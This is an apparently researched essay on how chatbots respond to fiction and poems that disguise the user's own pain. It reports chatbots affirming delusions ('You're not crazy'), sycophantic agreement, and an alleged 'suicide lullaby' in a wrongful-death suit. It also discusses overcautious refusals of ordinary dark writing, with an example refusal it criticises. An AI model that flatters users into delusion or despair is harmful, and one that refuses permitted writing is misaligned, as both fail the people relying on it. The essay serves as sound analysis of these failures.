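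Sycophantic advice can still reduce disagreement. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied 1,500 people across 30 decision settings and found that such advice narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions. They attribute this to people allowing for the flattery and still learning from the advice. That may work less well for a family argument, where nearly everything the AI knows came from the person asking.

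### What friends do to each other

People took each other's side long before chatbots existed. In *Co–Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys*, Rose (2002) coined the term "co-rumination" for friends discussing a problem at length, returning to it repeatedly, speculating about it and dwelling on how bad it feels. Rose surveyed 608 pupils, aged about eight to 15, and found that those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more emotional distress.

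Co-rumination is hard to notice in oneself because the conversations that deepen the distress are also the ones that feel most like friendship. *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents' Social Networks* (2026) notes that some adolescents benefit while others become more anxious or depressed, and that the best friend's symptoms can also increase. *Investigating links between co-rumination and personality, social functioning, and emotional well-being* (2026) reports that most of this research is about people aged 12 to 22, so the findings may not apply to a middle-aged man writing in his diary.

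If the man rang a friend every night about the row, the friend would eventually get tired, change the subject or point out that the man had been rude too. The friend might also know the brother. A chatbot doesn't get tired or have troubles of its own, and it is available at three in the morning. Talking to it can therefore spare a friend some distress, but it also removes one of the usual reasons such conversations end.

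### Weeks of talking

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who talked longest ended up lonelier, spent less time with other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness might have led to longer conversations. Use was also fairly light, with the heaviest user averaging 28 minutes a day.

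When the researchers assigned the subject at random, people assigned personal subjects became very slightly lonelier than people who could talk about anything, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang et al., 2026) appears to report on the same trial, with the same number of people and the same three kinds of topic. Participants' preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from people towards AI, but only when their conversations turned personal.

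The most useful trial for judging the effects of emotional conversations with AI is Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to discuss either emotional subjects or British politics with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After one week, the emotional group scored 7 points higher on a 100-point scale of reliance on the AI, which included wanting to bring it problems between sessions. After four weeks, the difference was 10 points.

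The emotional group finished with slightly worse emotional health than the politics group, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people in a separate study who had only one conversation all month, the politics group had improved and the emotional group was about the same. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, but the pattern suggests that the emotional conversations did little good rather than harm.

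About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependence. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who discussed emotions instead of politics. The team also rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones tended to act more like a friend.

Agreement itself had a modest effect over time. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who used an agreeable AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral one. Users of the agreeable AI spent as much time with other people as before, but became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to close friends and family.

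In a shorter experiment by the same team, after a single conversation with an agreeable AI, people felt more strongly that they had already talked about their problem enough, and they expected a friend or relative to take more effort to understand them. This suggests that the man could finish an evening's writing feeling he had dealt with the row, although his brother had heard nothing from him.

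Other results are mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The two groups showed no overall difference in loneliness or relationships. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that lasting companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. However, only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey, and people who were already unhappy may have sought out AI companions.

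### Building a delusion together

In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old medical professional whose brother had died three years earlier. After a long stretch on call without sleep, she asked GPT-4o whether he had left behind an AI version of himself. During another sleepless night, she gave it details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could not replace him, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were on their way. As her conviction grew, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

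Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing she could communicate with her brother. The delusions cleared up with antipsychotic medication. Pierre and colleagues list several other possible causes, including a prescribed stimulant, lack of sleep, an existing mood disorder and her tendency to magical thinking. The delusions returned three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotic, gone back on the stimulant and slept badly again. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate" and which had done little to encourage the delusions.

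The literary instruction is the most important detail for co-writing. The chatbot also told her that a door hadn't locked and was waiting for her to knock again in the right rhythm. That would be a decent image in a short story, but she was asking about her actual brother. The chatbot gave her both the warning and the image on the same night.

Other cases are similar. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, it suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with grandiose delusions, a fever and a week of total insomnia, so her doctors also looked for physical causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man with drug-induced mania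 whose chatbot backed up his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the complete chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them. One wrote at length as a prophet uniting the world's religions and tried to found a church. Another came to believe that they were under surveillance and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. The team did not compare these logs with ordinary conversations, where the figure might also be high.

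The philosopher Lucy Osler argues in *Hallucinating with AI* that a person and a chatbot can produce false beliefs together. She draws on distributed cognition, the theory that people think partly with things outside their heads, such as a notebook that serves as part of someone's memory. A notebook keeps a false belief as its owner wrote it, but a chatbot can also confirm the belief and add details for the person to build on. Osler says the stories people tell about themselves can go wrong in this way too.

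Her account fits the first night of the woman who lost her brother better than the relapse. There is also an older, competing explanation. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson (2025) point out that people with psychosis have long worked books, films and new technology into their delusions. They accept that sycophancy may make chatbots worse than films, which can't answer back.

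Fiction may make the problem harder to catch. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) describes tests with simulated users in which chatbots were more likely to reinforce a delusion when the user only hinted at it. A user could hint at a delusion by asking for a story whose heroine discovers that her neighbours are spies, but most people who ask for that story just want a thriller.

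### How common is it?

Case reports show that something can happen, but doctors publish the striking ones, so hospital records are a better guide to how often it happens. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* searched Vanderbilt University Medical Center's records from December 2022 to April 2026 and found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. The researchers judged that 28 of them had "AI psychosis", or about eight a year at one large American hospital system.

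The true number could be higher, because doctors record chatbot use only if they ask about it or a patient mentions it. It could also be lower, since the raters had to judge the chatbot's role from the notes. Calculating a risk per user would require knowing how many of the hospital's potential patients use chatbots. Moore and colleagues cite another search of psychiatric notes, which found 38 patients whose notes suggested that a chatbot may have harmed their mental health. Both figures support the Vanderbilt team's description of the problem as "infrequent but real".

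The Vanderbilt raters also sorted the cases by the AI's role, using four categories that included "Co-Author" and "Amplifier". They chose "Amplifier" for 64% of the 28 cases, meaning that the AI had mostly strengthened distorted ideas that were already there. So joint authorship in Osler's sense may describe a minority of cases, although strengthening an idea can be hard to distinguish from helping to write it.

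Another 28 of the 73 patients had delusions about AI but no record of having talked to one, as Carlbring and Andersson would expect. Among those with AI psychosis, 61% were having their first psychotic episode. People having a first episode often have no diagnosis yet, so there is no obvious reason for caution in how they use the chatbot or how it responds.

### Being believed

A chatbot that doubted everyone would fail people too. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, participants expected a human listener to be more supportive than an AI but also considerably more judgmental, by 0.71 standard deviations. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a survey of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, quotes a participant who could not afford therapy and "needed somewhere to talk through what had happened". The chatbot made this person feel understood.

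Survivors of sexual assault have particular reason to expect a cold reception, given how raters responded to such narrators in the study by Delker and colleagues. If the AI responds to a woman's account of an assault with a question about how the man saw it, she may conclude that it doesn't believe her either, and she may not tell anyone else.

People with a psychiatric diagnosis face a similar difficulty, because listeners can attribute anything they report to the illness. A woman with schizophrenia whose neighbour really is harassing her needs someone to take that seriously. Chatbots are not reliably fairer than human listeners. Moore and colleagues cite earlier tests in which chatbots expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions.

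The sycophancy experiments don't show that believing such people is harmful, because they measured approval of what the user had done, mostly in everyday disputes such as leaving someone out or interfering in their business. A chatbot can accept that a woman's husband took her bank card and that she was frightened without claiming to know why he did it or approving of everything she did in response.

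The AI still can't check whether the husband took the card. An abusive man might also ask a chatbot to help him write about his marriage, without the feedback from women and children that Michael White sought in his work with such men. Doubting every account of cruelty at home would hurt many people who are telling the truth, but a chatbot that endorses every account will sometimes help a violent husband describe himself as the victim.

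## What do developers' rules say about fiction that is about the user?

A chatbot that takes a user's account of cruelty seriously still needs a way to handle a request for a story or poem about it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI tells its models to use the information they have about a person when interpreting a request, but not to decide privately what that person really wants. Both instructions apply to the woman in the spare room, but they don't settle what to do about her story.

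### Guessing what someone wants

OpenAI published the current version of its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values behind it: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions as well as their literal instructions. A new subsection covers how earlier conversations, stored memories and other evidence should inform that understanding. If the woman has told ChatGPT about her divorce and then asks for a story about a divorced woman, the model therefore has good reason to connect the two.

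The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail people in situations they didn't foresee. The passage also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the person's judgement with the model's and risks "paternalism or worse". OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might see the request after more thought. It can raise those considerations, but it must not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made.

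OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. This example suits the man who fell out with his brother, because he already knows that his furious letter is about himself. If he asks for help with it, the chatbot can ask whether he wants to send it tonight and then help him write it.

The woman may have written "a woman" precisely to avoid being asked about herself. A question about how she is sleeping would show her that the chatbot took the story to be about her. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also wants models to work context in silently or naturally where they can, without overriding the details of the request or giving away private information. Using the context silently would spare her the question. But if the chatbot tries to protect her by quietly giving the character a loyal friend and a job offer, she gets a gentler story than she asked for and doesn't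 know why. That might count as care, but it fits badly with honesty and with OpenAI's stated aim of strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. The complaint seems fair for the angry email example, since most people would agree that a pause does no harm. An example about a thinly disguised short story would have been more useful.

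### Who can overrule whom

OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority, and higher-level instructions override lower-level ones. The table follows the October 2025 version. Mowshowitz found the ranking essentially unchanged a year later. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | Who sets it | What it could mean for a personal story |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, with no exceptions | The model won't write a poem urging its reader to self-harm, whoever asks |
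| System | OpenAI, which can vary it by product or by the user's age | A 15-year-old's story about an eating disorder gets extra care |
| Developer | The company that built the app | A memoir app asks for upbeat chapters |
| User | The person writing | The nurse asks the AI to keep the rhubarb crumble |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default that context alone can change | A sailor in a story swears, although nobody asked for swearing |

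To avoid being paternalistic, OpenAI puts as many rules as it can at the lowest level of authority, which leaves a lot of room for dark fiction. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules from early 2025, including permission for erotica and gore in appropriate contexts.

Developer-level instructions matter for anyone who writes through a memoir or journaling app. If the app's maker has asked for upbeat chapters and the nurse asks for a bleak one, the model should follow the app's maker. OpenAI notes that users may not know such instructions exist, so the nurse could easily conclude that the AI can't write a sad chapter, or that hers wasn't really sad.

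### Editing despair

The ranking determines which rule takes priority, but the model must first decide which rules apply. Under the early 2025 list, models should comply when users ask them to transform sensitive material, but should not encourage self-harm. A user might paste in a diary entry that ends "Nothing is going to get better" and ask the chatbot to make it more powerful. The user supplied the text, so the request is for a transformation, which favours helping. But a more powerful version would make a more persuasive case for despair, and the user would be the first to read it.

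The model should refuse the edit if it would encourage self-harm, because no user can override a root-level rule. If the entry is ordinary sad writing, the model should edit it as well as it can. The ranking doesn't determine which case applies, so the outcome depends on the model's judgement about the writer. OpenAI uses requests for self-harm instructions as an example of "a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm".

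OpenAI also tells models to default to inaction when two root-level rules conflict. This makes sense for questions about weapons, where not answering rarely hurts anyone, but it works less well when someone has just shown a chatbot the worst page of their diary, because they will take a refusal as a reaction to what they wrote.

For users under 18, OpenAI asks models to take extra care with self-harm and suicide, body image, graphic content, romantic or sexualised roleplay, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. A teenager's story about a girl who hides her eating disorder from her parents could involve several of these. The story might also be the teenager's first attempt to put any of this into words. OpenAI wants models to avoid both condescending to teenagers and treating them as adults, which is sensible advice but doesn't specify how to reply to the story.

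### Rules or character

Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. OpenAI removed or cut back passages on kindness, curiosity and loving humanity, which it classed as style guidance. Mowshowitz would have given them more authority, and objects that loving humanity isn't a style.

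A model that relies on character may respond well to signs that no rule mentions, such as a suspiciously exact description of a spare room's layout, but its choices are harder to check. If the woman complained that Claude had asked about her divorce when she wanted fiction, she could argue that this was tactless but might have no specific rule to cite. With a rule, she could at least say whether the model had followed it.

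Neither Anthropic's constitution nor OpenAI's Model Spec guarantees how a model will behave. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, but warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. The company wrote it for its general-access models and says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that the models in its products did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

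### What the tests measure

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress better, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update cut responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80%. How many bad responses remain depends on how common they were before. If 10 in every 100 relevant conversations had contained one, two to four still would, and if one in 100 had, two to four in every 1,000 still would.

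The addendum introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance, mental health and resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. These benchmarks could miss a disguised personal story. A jailbreak test may include a story that hides a forbidden request, but the woman is only disguising a person and isn't asking for anything forbidden. The closest test so far is probably the one in which simulated users only hinted at their delusions, since people who write fiction about themselves are usually indirect too.

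A model could lower its rate of bad responses partly by treating more people as if they were in danger, without getting better at telling who is. To rule this out, testers would have to include sad stories and poems by people who are not at risk and count how often the model refused them.

Long conversations add a technical difficulty. OpenAI explained in 2025 that when a ChatGPT conversation outgrows what the model can process, the system drops part of it and prioritizes the newest and most relevant material. Someone might mention a suicide attempt on the first evening and, weeks later in the same conversation, ask for a poem about sleep. If the system has dropped the first evening, the chatbot can't take the attempt into account when it responds, but the user may think it has.

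An independent test was much less favorable than OpenAI's own figures. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested the product extensively and found that it failed in five key areas. The two results are compatible, because a model can improve a great deal on its previous version and still fall short of a child safety group's standards.

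### The Austin Gordon lawsuit

Austin Gordon died in November 2025 at age 40. His mother, Stephanie Gray, has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death in a California state court. The account below is based on the allegations in her complaint, not on court findings.

According to Courthouse News, Gordon was struggling with the end of a long relationship, and was in therapy and taking medication. The complaint states that he became emotionally dependent on ChatGPT in late 2024. He and ChatGPT had nicknames for each other, and when he told it he loved it, it said it loved him too. He had described his mental health struggles to it in detail and told it he did not want to die.

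The complaint alleges that in October 2025 ChatGPT reworked his favourite childhood book, Margaret Wise Brown's *Goodnight Moon*, into what the lawsuit calls a "suicide lullaby", described the end of existence as peaceful, and reassured him that he need not be afraid. CBS News reports that law enforcement found his body three days after that exchange ended, with a copy of the book beside him.

His mother blames this on OpenAI's choices, arguing that the company loosened restrictions on what ChatGPT could tell users in order to compete with its rivals. OpenAI called the death a "very tragic situation" and said it was reviewing the allegations, according to Particle News. It pointed to its training of models to detect distress, its de-escalation guidance and the advice it takes from mental health clinicians.

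The improvement OpenAI reported in its tests may not have applied to Gordon's conversations. The alleged exchange took place a few weeks after the October update, but the update changed the default model, and the complaint names an older one, "ChatGPT 4".

It would also be hard to establish how much the chatbot contributed to Gordon's death, since he was already having a very difficult year. But the complaint relies on more than the lullaby. It describes a year of growing attachment and alleges that Gordon had told the chatbot about his state of mind. If that is accurate, the chatbot had far more evidence about him than the woman's request for a short story gives about her.

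A rule against dangerous information doesn't address the lullaby, whose alleged harm was that it offered comfort. People have long written poems that present death as rest, and a hospice patient or a widow might be grateful for one. The same poem can be dangerous for someone who is thinking about suicide, so a model can't judge it by its words alone.

OpenAI faces many other suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints from one week in October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. Many of the states' claims resemble those they had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media.

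### When the chatbot refuses

Lawsuits push developers to prevent unsafe replies more than overcautious ones. A woman whose brother killed himself might want his eulogy to say so plainly, because her family has spent a week avoiding the word "suicide". If the chatbot replies with a hotline number and offers to write about his love of fishing, it avoids the subject too. She is unlikely to sue over that, and will probably write the eulogy herself or leave the word out.

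A survivor of sexual assault who wants an essay edited could have a similar experience, and she could take a refusal to mean that the subject is unfit for readers. A novelist writing a suicidal character loses less, but still goes without an editor's help on the scene that may need it most.

Even a fairly accurate model would make this mistake often, because most people who write about death are not in immediate danger. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 people who ask for help with a dark poem is at serious risk, and that a model correctly flags 90% of those people and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. In 10,000 requests, it would correctly flag 90 people and wrongly flag 990. If it refused everyone it flagged, it would refuse 11 people who were not at serious risk for each person who was, and the person at risk might be refused just after telling someone for the first time.

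## How should a model answer a creative request about the user's own pain?

A chatbot can respond to a dark request in many ways besides refusing it. No trial seems to have compared replies to a disguised personal story, so advice has to rest on evidence from related fields. Some of this evidence comes from creative-writing teachers, who have long read disturbing stories by people they barely know.

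### Craft, care or help with the writing

In April 2007 a student at Virginia Tech shot and killed 32 people. Two of his violent plays appeared online, and people asked whether his writing teachers should have seen a warning in them. Edward Falco, who taught there, replied in *Creative Writing and the Virginia Tech Massacre* (The Chronicle of Higher Education) that there is a "huge difference between writing about violence and behaving violently". That August the department's seven creative-writing professors approved a list of questions for judging whether a student's writing signalled danger. *Crisis of Conscience* (Hummel, 2007) reports that they were possibly the first in American history to do so.

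*Responding to Disturbing Creative Writing* (2007), from Virginia Tech's Department of English, also gives strong reasons to treat a dark story as craft. "It is impossible to predict behavior on the basis of writing alone," the professors wrote, and they did not want teachers to feel they had to act as therapists or police officers. They added that some of the greatest literature, from Catullus to Toni Morrison, is deeply disturbing. The forensic psychologist Dewey Cornell told Edutopia that he would not ask teachers to make a judgement that even trained psychologists find difficult. A chatbot often knows less about the writer than a teacher does. A person who writes "a man" instead of "I" has also decided how much to reveal, and a model should respect that decision.

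The argument for putting care first is that people in trouble often don't say so. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) collects some of the evidence. In 35 consultations with British family doctors, only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss. Some women who had experienced domestic abuse told a friend or relative only after that person noticed something was wrong and asked. Of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services, staff had judged 88% to be at low or no immediate risk when they last saw them. A reassuring impression therefore can't be relied on to rule out danger, although the figure doesn't show that most such judgements are wrong, because it leaves out everyone who survived.

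People may also tell a machine more than they would tell a person. In a screening interview with a virtual human, participants who believed it was fully automated were less afraid to disclose things and showed their sadness more intensely. A story about "a woman" could be the only hint anyone gets of the writer's own pain. James Madison University tells its teachers that the worst response to disturbing student work is to ignore it.

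Writing-for-wellbeing practitioners suggest a third approach, which is to help the person write and supply words only when they ask. McBarron (2026), in *Exploring the Writing for Wellbeing Landscape*, argues for facilitated writing, in which an experienced guide takes people through the process. This doesn't rule out supplying words, and McBarron describes how John Killick writes poems with people who have dementia. *The House with a Million Windows* has a similar aim, and presents the AI's versions as views to look through rather than drafts to accept. A helper like this doesn't have to decide whether a story is a confession, because a question such as "What does he notice when he comes home?" is useful whether or not it is one.

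Helping the person write risks the least if the model guesses wrong, but the evidence for it is thin. McBarron selected the studies and cases that had influenced her, and she calls the findings on expressive writing mixed. In the gratitude experiment by Bui and colleagues, suggested wording improved people's mood slightly more than questions did. Questions also annoy someone who wanted a story to read. Helping the person write is probably the best default for someone who has already started writing. Someone who asks for a finished story should usually get one, unless there are signs of danger.

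### Signs that a story is about its author

The table lists some reasons to suspect that a character stands for the user. Most are common sense, and a few come from the Virginia Tech questions.

| Sign | Why it may point to the user | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The character shares the user's age, job or home | The user has mentioned the same facts elsewhere | Novelists borrow from their own lives, and the user may have a friend in the same position |
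| "He" becomes "I" halfway through | The disguise has slipped | The user may have changed narrators between drafts |
| There are exact details that the plot doesn't need | People remember odd things about real events | Good writers invent odd things on purpose |
| One character gets all the blame and nobody in the story questions it | The user may be venting | Beginners often write this way about invented people |
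| The user rejects any other ending | They may need this one to be true | A genre or a class assignment may require it |
| The user can't discuss the story as a story | They may not think of it as one | Few people have practice in talking about narrators and imagery |
| The user keeps asking for the same story | They may be stuck | They may enjoy the variations |

The one-sided blame may even be a sign of an invented account, since in the experiment on real and imaginary traumas it was some of the imaginary essays that had one-sided villains.

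Repeated requests are surprisingly common, so repetition is weaker evidence than it seems. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) studied more than 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. Among users with at least two conversations about fiction, the average user opened with a repeated or nearly repeated request about 42% of the time. For the most active 2% of users, the figure was 69%. The paper uses the term "infinite story demanders" for people who ask for much the same story for months.

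One user asked for more than 30 versions of a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to 1994 to stop her mother's forced marriage. These requests are weak evidence about the user's own parents, since the same person also asked for a fake news article about a McDonald's milkshake that poisons its customers, and put the actor Matthew Broderick into more than 200 conversations. Gupta and colleagues say they can't know why people generate these stories, but suspect that many like reading endless variations. People who enjoy the stories can still have a problem with them, though. The researchers quote a Reddit user who felt "extremely addicted" to AI story generators and couldn't stop.

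Knowing that a story is about the user does little to show whether the user is in danger. An expert group convened by the American Association of Suicidology included threatening suicide, looking for ways to do it, and talking or writing about death among the signs that call for immediate help. It included hopelessness and changes in sleep among the signs that call for contacting a professional. Treating writing about death as urgent may be sensible for someone who knows the writer, but a chatbot that applied this rule literally would treat every elegy as an emergency.

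Sadness is also an unreliable sign of depression. In an American survey that Peart and colleagues describe, men reported more anger attacks, substance misuse and risk-taking than women. When the researchers counted these alongside the usual symptoms, about as many men as women met the criteria for depression (33.3% and 30.6%). A depressed man might therefore ask for a story about a fight in a car park rather than a sad story.

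### When to ask "is this about you?"

The Virginia Tech Department of English advises teachers to begin with questions about the text, such as what inspired it, what motivates the characters and which published works influenced it, and then let the student talk. The student can choose whether to say "it's about my stepfather" or just mention Stephen King. Before writing, a chatbot could ask "how close to real events should this stay?" This gives the user the same choice about what to disclose, and the answer would help the chatbot write the piece.

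Asking users directly whether the story is about them helps when the answer would change the reply. If a user switches between "he" and "I", for example, the answer may determine whether the chatbot can invent details. The question can also be a relief to someone who has been hinting and hoping that somebody will notice.

Asking users about their own pain intrudes when they chose fiction to avoid that conversation, and more so if they have to answer before they get their story. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* found in a survey that people with recent mental health problems had most often turned to AI because opening up to others felt hard, rather than because care was out of reach. A chatbot that presses them to disclose their pain brings back that difficulty. It should probably ask at most once and accept a no.

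A denial of harmful intent proves little. In Star Tribune's *Did a student's dark thoughts translate to ill intent?*, a creative-writing teacher recalls asking a student a carefully scripted question about whether he planned to harm himself or others. He replied that if he were planning a shooting, "I wouldn't tell you about it, would I?"

If a user seems to be at risk of suicide, tact matters less, and the chatbot should ask about suicide plainly, even if the story is about someone else. American accreditation rules require mental health services to screen everyone aged 12 or over for suicidal thoughts with a validated set of questions, because clinicians can't count on patients to raise the subject.

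### The man whose wife leaves

Martin, another invented user, separated from his wife two months ago and mentioned it to the chatbot when he wanted help with a tenancy agreement. One evening he asks for a short story about "a man" whose wife leaves him, in which it is all the man's fault. He has come back every evening since for a new version, and this is the eighth evening.

Martin is more like the recently separated adults in Sbarra's trial, some of whom did worse after writing about their marriage, than like most people who write fiction. But he is reading rather than writing, so that result may not apply to him. He may also be right about whose fault it was. If he lied to his wife for years, a story that admits it could be the most honest account he has faced. A chatbot that tells him it's never just one person's fault is making a claim about a marriage it knows almost nothing about.

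Here are four replies the chatbot might give. It could simply comply:

> Here's a new version. "She had left the hall light on, as you would for a child. He stood under it and counted the birthdays he had forgotten, and remembered the winter he never asked about her mother. He had sent her away himself, a little at a time."

Martin's request is reasonable, and on the first evening a story like this would be a reasonable answer. By the eighth, he has read seven stories that blame him, each with new evidence that the chatbot made up. He never mentioned birthdays or his mother-in-law, but most husbands have forgotten something, and he could easily come to believe he did these things too. Some of the students who used DiaryMate took on feelings that the AI had suggested, and unlike Martin, they weren't asking for blame.

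It could refuse:

> I can't write this story. Focusing on blame like this may be harmful to you.

This interrupts the repetition, but that is its only merit. Martin has given no sign of danger, and a story about a failed marriage is ordinary fiction. Peart and colleagues cite research in which women stopped seeking help after dismissive or judgmental responses from their doctors, and men are generally less likely than women to seek help for mental health problems. Martin may conclude that what he did is too shameful even for a machine. He can also get the same story from another chatbot within a minute.

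It could redirect him to help:

> It sounds as though you're going through a painful separation. I'd encourage you to speak to a therapist or call a helpline.

Martin might benefit from a therapist, and models more often err by failing to mention help. Peart and colleagues wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday matters, such as replying to a friend and making dinner, and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Three community mental health support workers set the standard for a good reply. Four of the six models met that standard in 26 to 59% of conversations when the signs came in a single message, but in only 3 to 6% when the same signs were spread over the conversation. The best model, Claude Opus 5, fell short in 13% of the spread-out conversations.

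But the support workers' standards ranged from finishing the task and gently suggesting support to pausing the task to address the concern. Nothing Martin has written so far seems to call for a pause. Redirecting him also takes away the story and offers what he may have been avoiding, a conversation in which he has to explain himself to a stranger.

Or it could ask and offer choices:

> I can write another. In all seven so far, everything is his fault and she hardly speaks. I could keep it that way, follow him through the next morning, or give you an opening line to continue yourself. If some of this comes from your own life, you don't have to tell me. But if the evenings are hard at the moment, is there someone you'd feel able to ring?

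This is probably the best of the four. It mentions the pattern without diagnosing Martin and still offers to write the story. Following the man through the next morning shifts the focus from what is wrong with him to what he does, which is closer to the concrete thinking that helped in some of the rumination experiments. Martin can easily ignore the question about ringing someone. The remark that "everything is his fault and she hardly speaks" is honest, and participants in the survey of people with mental health problems preferred honesty to warmth in a chatbot.

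Offering Martin fresh choices could keep him coming back for longer than a dull eighth version would, which is a risk. The chatbot has left out the wife's side of the story because it would have to invent her thoughts, and he might read them as her forgiveness or her contempt. If he picks the same story again, the chatbot should write it. A ban after eight sad stories would be hard to justify, though one could argue for stopping. If nothing has changed after another week, the chatbot could tell him that a fifteenth version probably won't show him anything new, and ask what he hopes it will do.

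This reply depends on the chatbot having a record of the other seven evenings, which it won't have if Martin opens a new chat each time and the product has no memory. Peart and colleagues describe an experiment on suicide risk in which three assistants responded appropriately in 87.5% of cases when they got all of a user's messages in one prompt, but in only 41.7% when they got the messages separately.

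### A poet, and someone in danger

A poet asks for help with an elegy for her sister. She wants no consolation in it, and wants the last stanza to feel like a door closing. Her request may be darker than Martin's, but she knows what she wants the poem to do and can talk about how it works. The chatbot should discuss line breaks and ask for details, such as what her sister kept in her coat pockets. It should not add a hopeful image like a sunrise, or a helpline number. *The House with a Million Windows* points out that writing can affect the writer indirectly, by connecting them with a wider range of meanings, and doesn't have to aim at improving their mood.

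But she is bereaved, and being a good poet doesn't protect anyone from despair. If she later writes that she will be with her sister by the weekend, the chatbot should stop discussing the poem and ask what she means.

Another user asks for a goodbye poem to leave for his children. He says he needs it tonight and has everything ready. The chatbot shouldn't write the poem, offer three versions of it or ask about its form. It might reply:

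> I'm not going to write this, because I'm worried that you're about to kill yourself. Are you? Please call emergency services or a crisis line now. Is anyone with you, or near enough to come over? If there's something you were going to use, put it out of reach while you call.

He has stated a time and preparations, so the chatbot doesn't need to infer anything from the style of a poem. If he answers that these details were for a character in a novel, the false alarm will have irritated him for a minute.

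### Practical guidance

The following advice is our inference from the evidence, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It is meant for users who are not in immediate danger.

- **Ask what the text is for.** "Will anyone else read this?" separates a eulogy from a diary entry in one short question. If the user has already explained, the chatbot should get on with it.
- **Keep to the stated facts.** In a memoir or a letter, the AI shouldn't add an event, a motive or a "because" that the person didn't supply. In fiction it has to invent, so it should find out which parts must stay true.
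- **Mark inventions.** A line under the draft, such as "I made up the birthdays", would let Martin separate the character's faults from his own. General warnings have worked badly in experiments, so the note should name the detail.
- **Offer several versions.** They should differ in how they interpret events, because three styles with the same verdict make the verdict look settled.
- **Leave the ending and the last draft to the person.** The AI can stop a paragraph early. Someone who is exhausted or has a funeral in the morning may want the whole thing, and should get it.
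- **Notice repetition.** The chatbot can describe what keeps recurring and ask whether the user wants it again. It shouldn't announce what the repetition means.
- **Do not force hope.** If the user wants a bleak story, the character doesn't need a loyal friend or a lesson. The AI shouldn't add despair that nobody asked for either.

Some of this advice conflicts. Several versions may help the nurse see her winter on the ward differently, but Martin already has seven, and noticing the repetition matters more for him. In remarks that Seton Hill University reproduces, Falco also warned that people can misuse written guidelines like the Virginia Tech document. A developer would misuse this list by turning it into a form to complete before every sad poem.

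### Who else is in the story, and who keeps it

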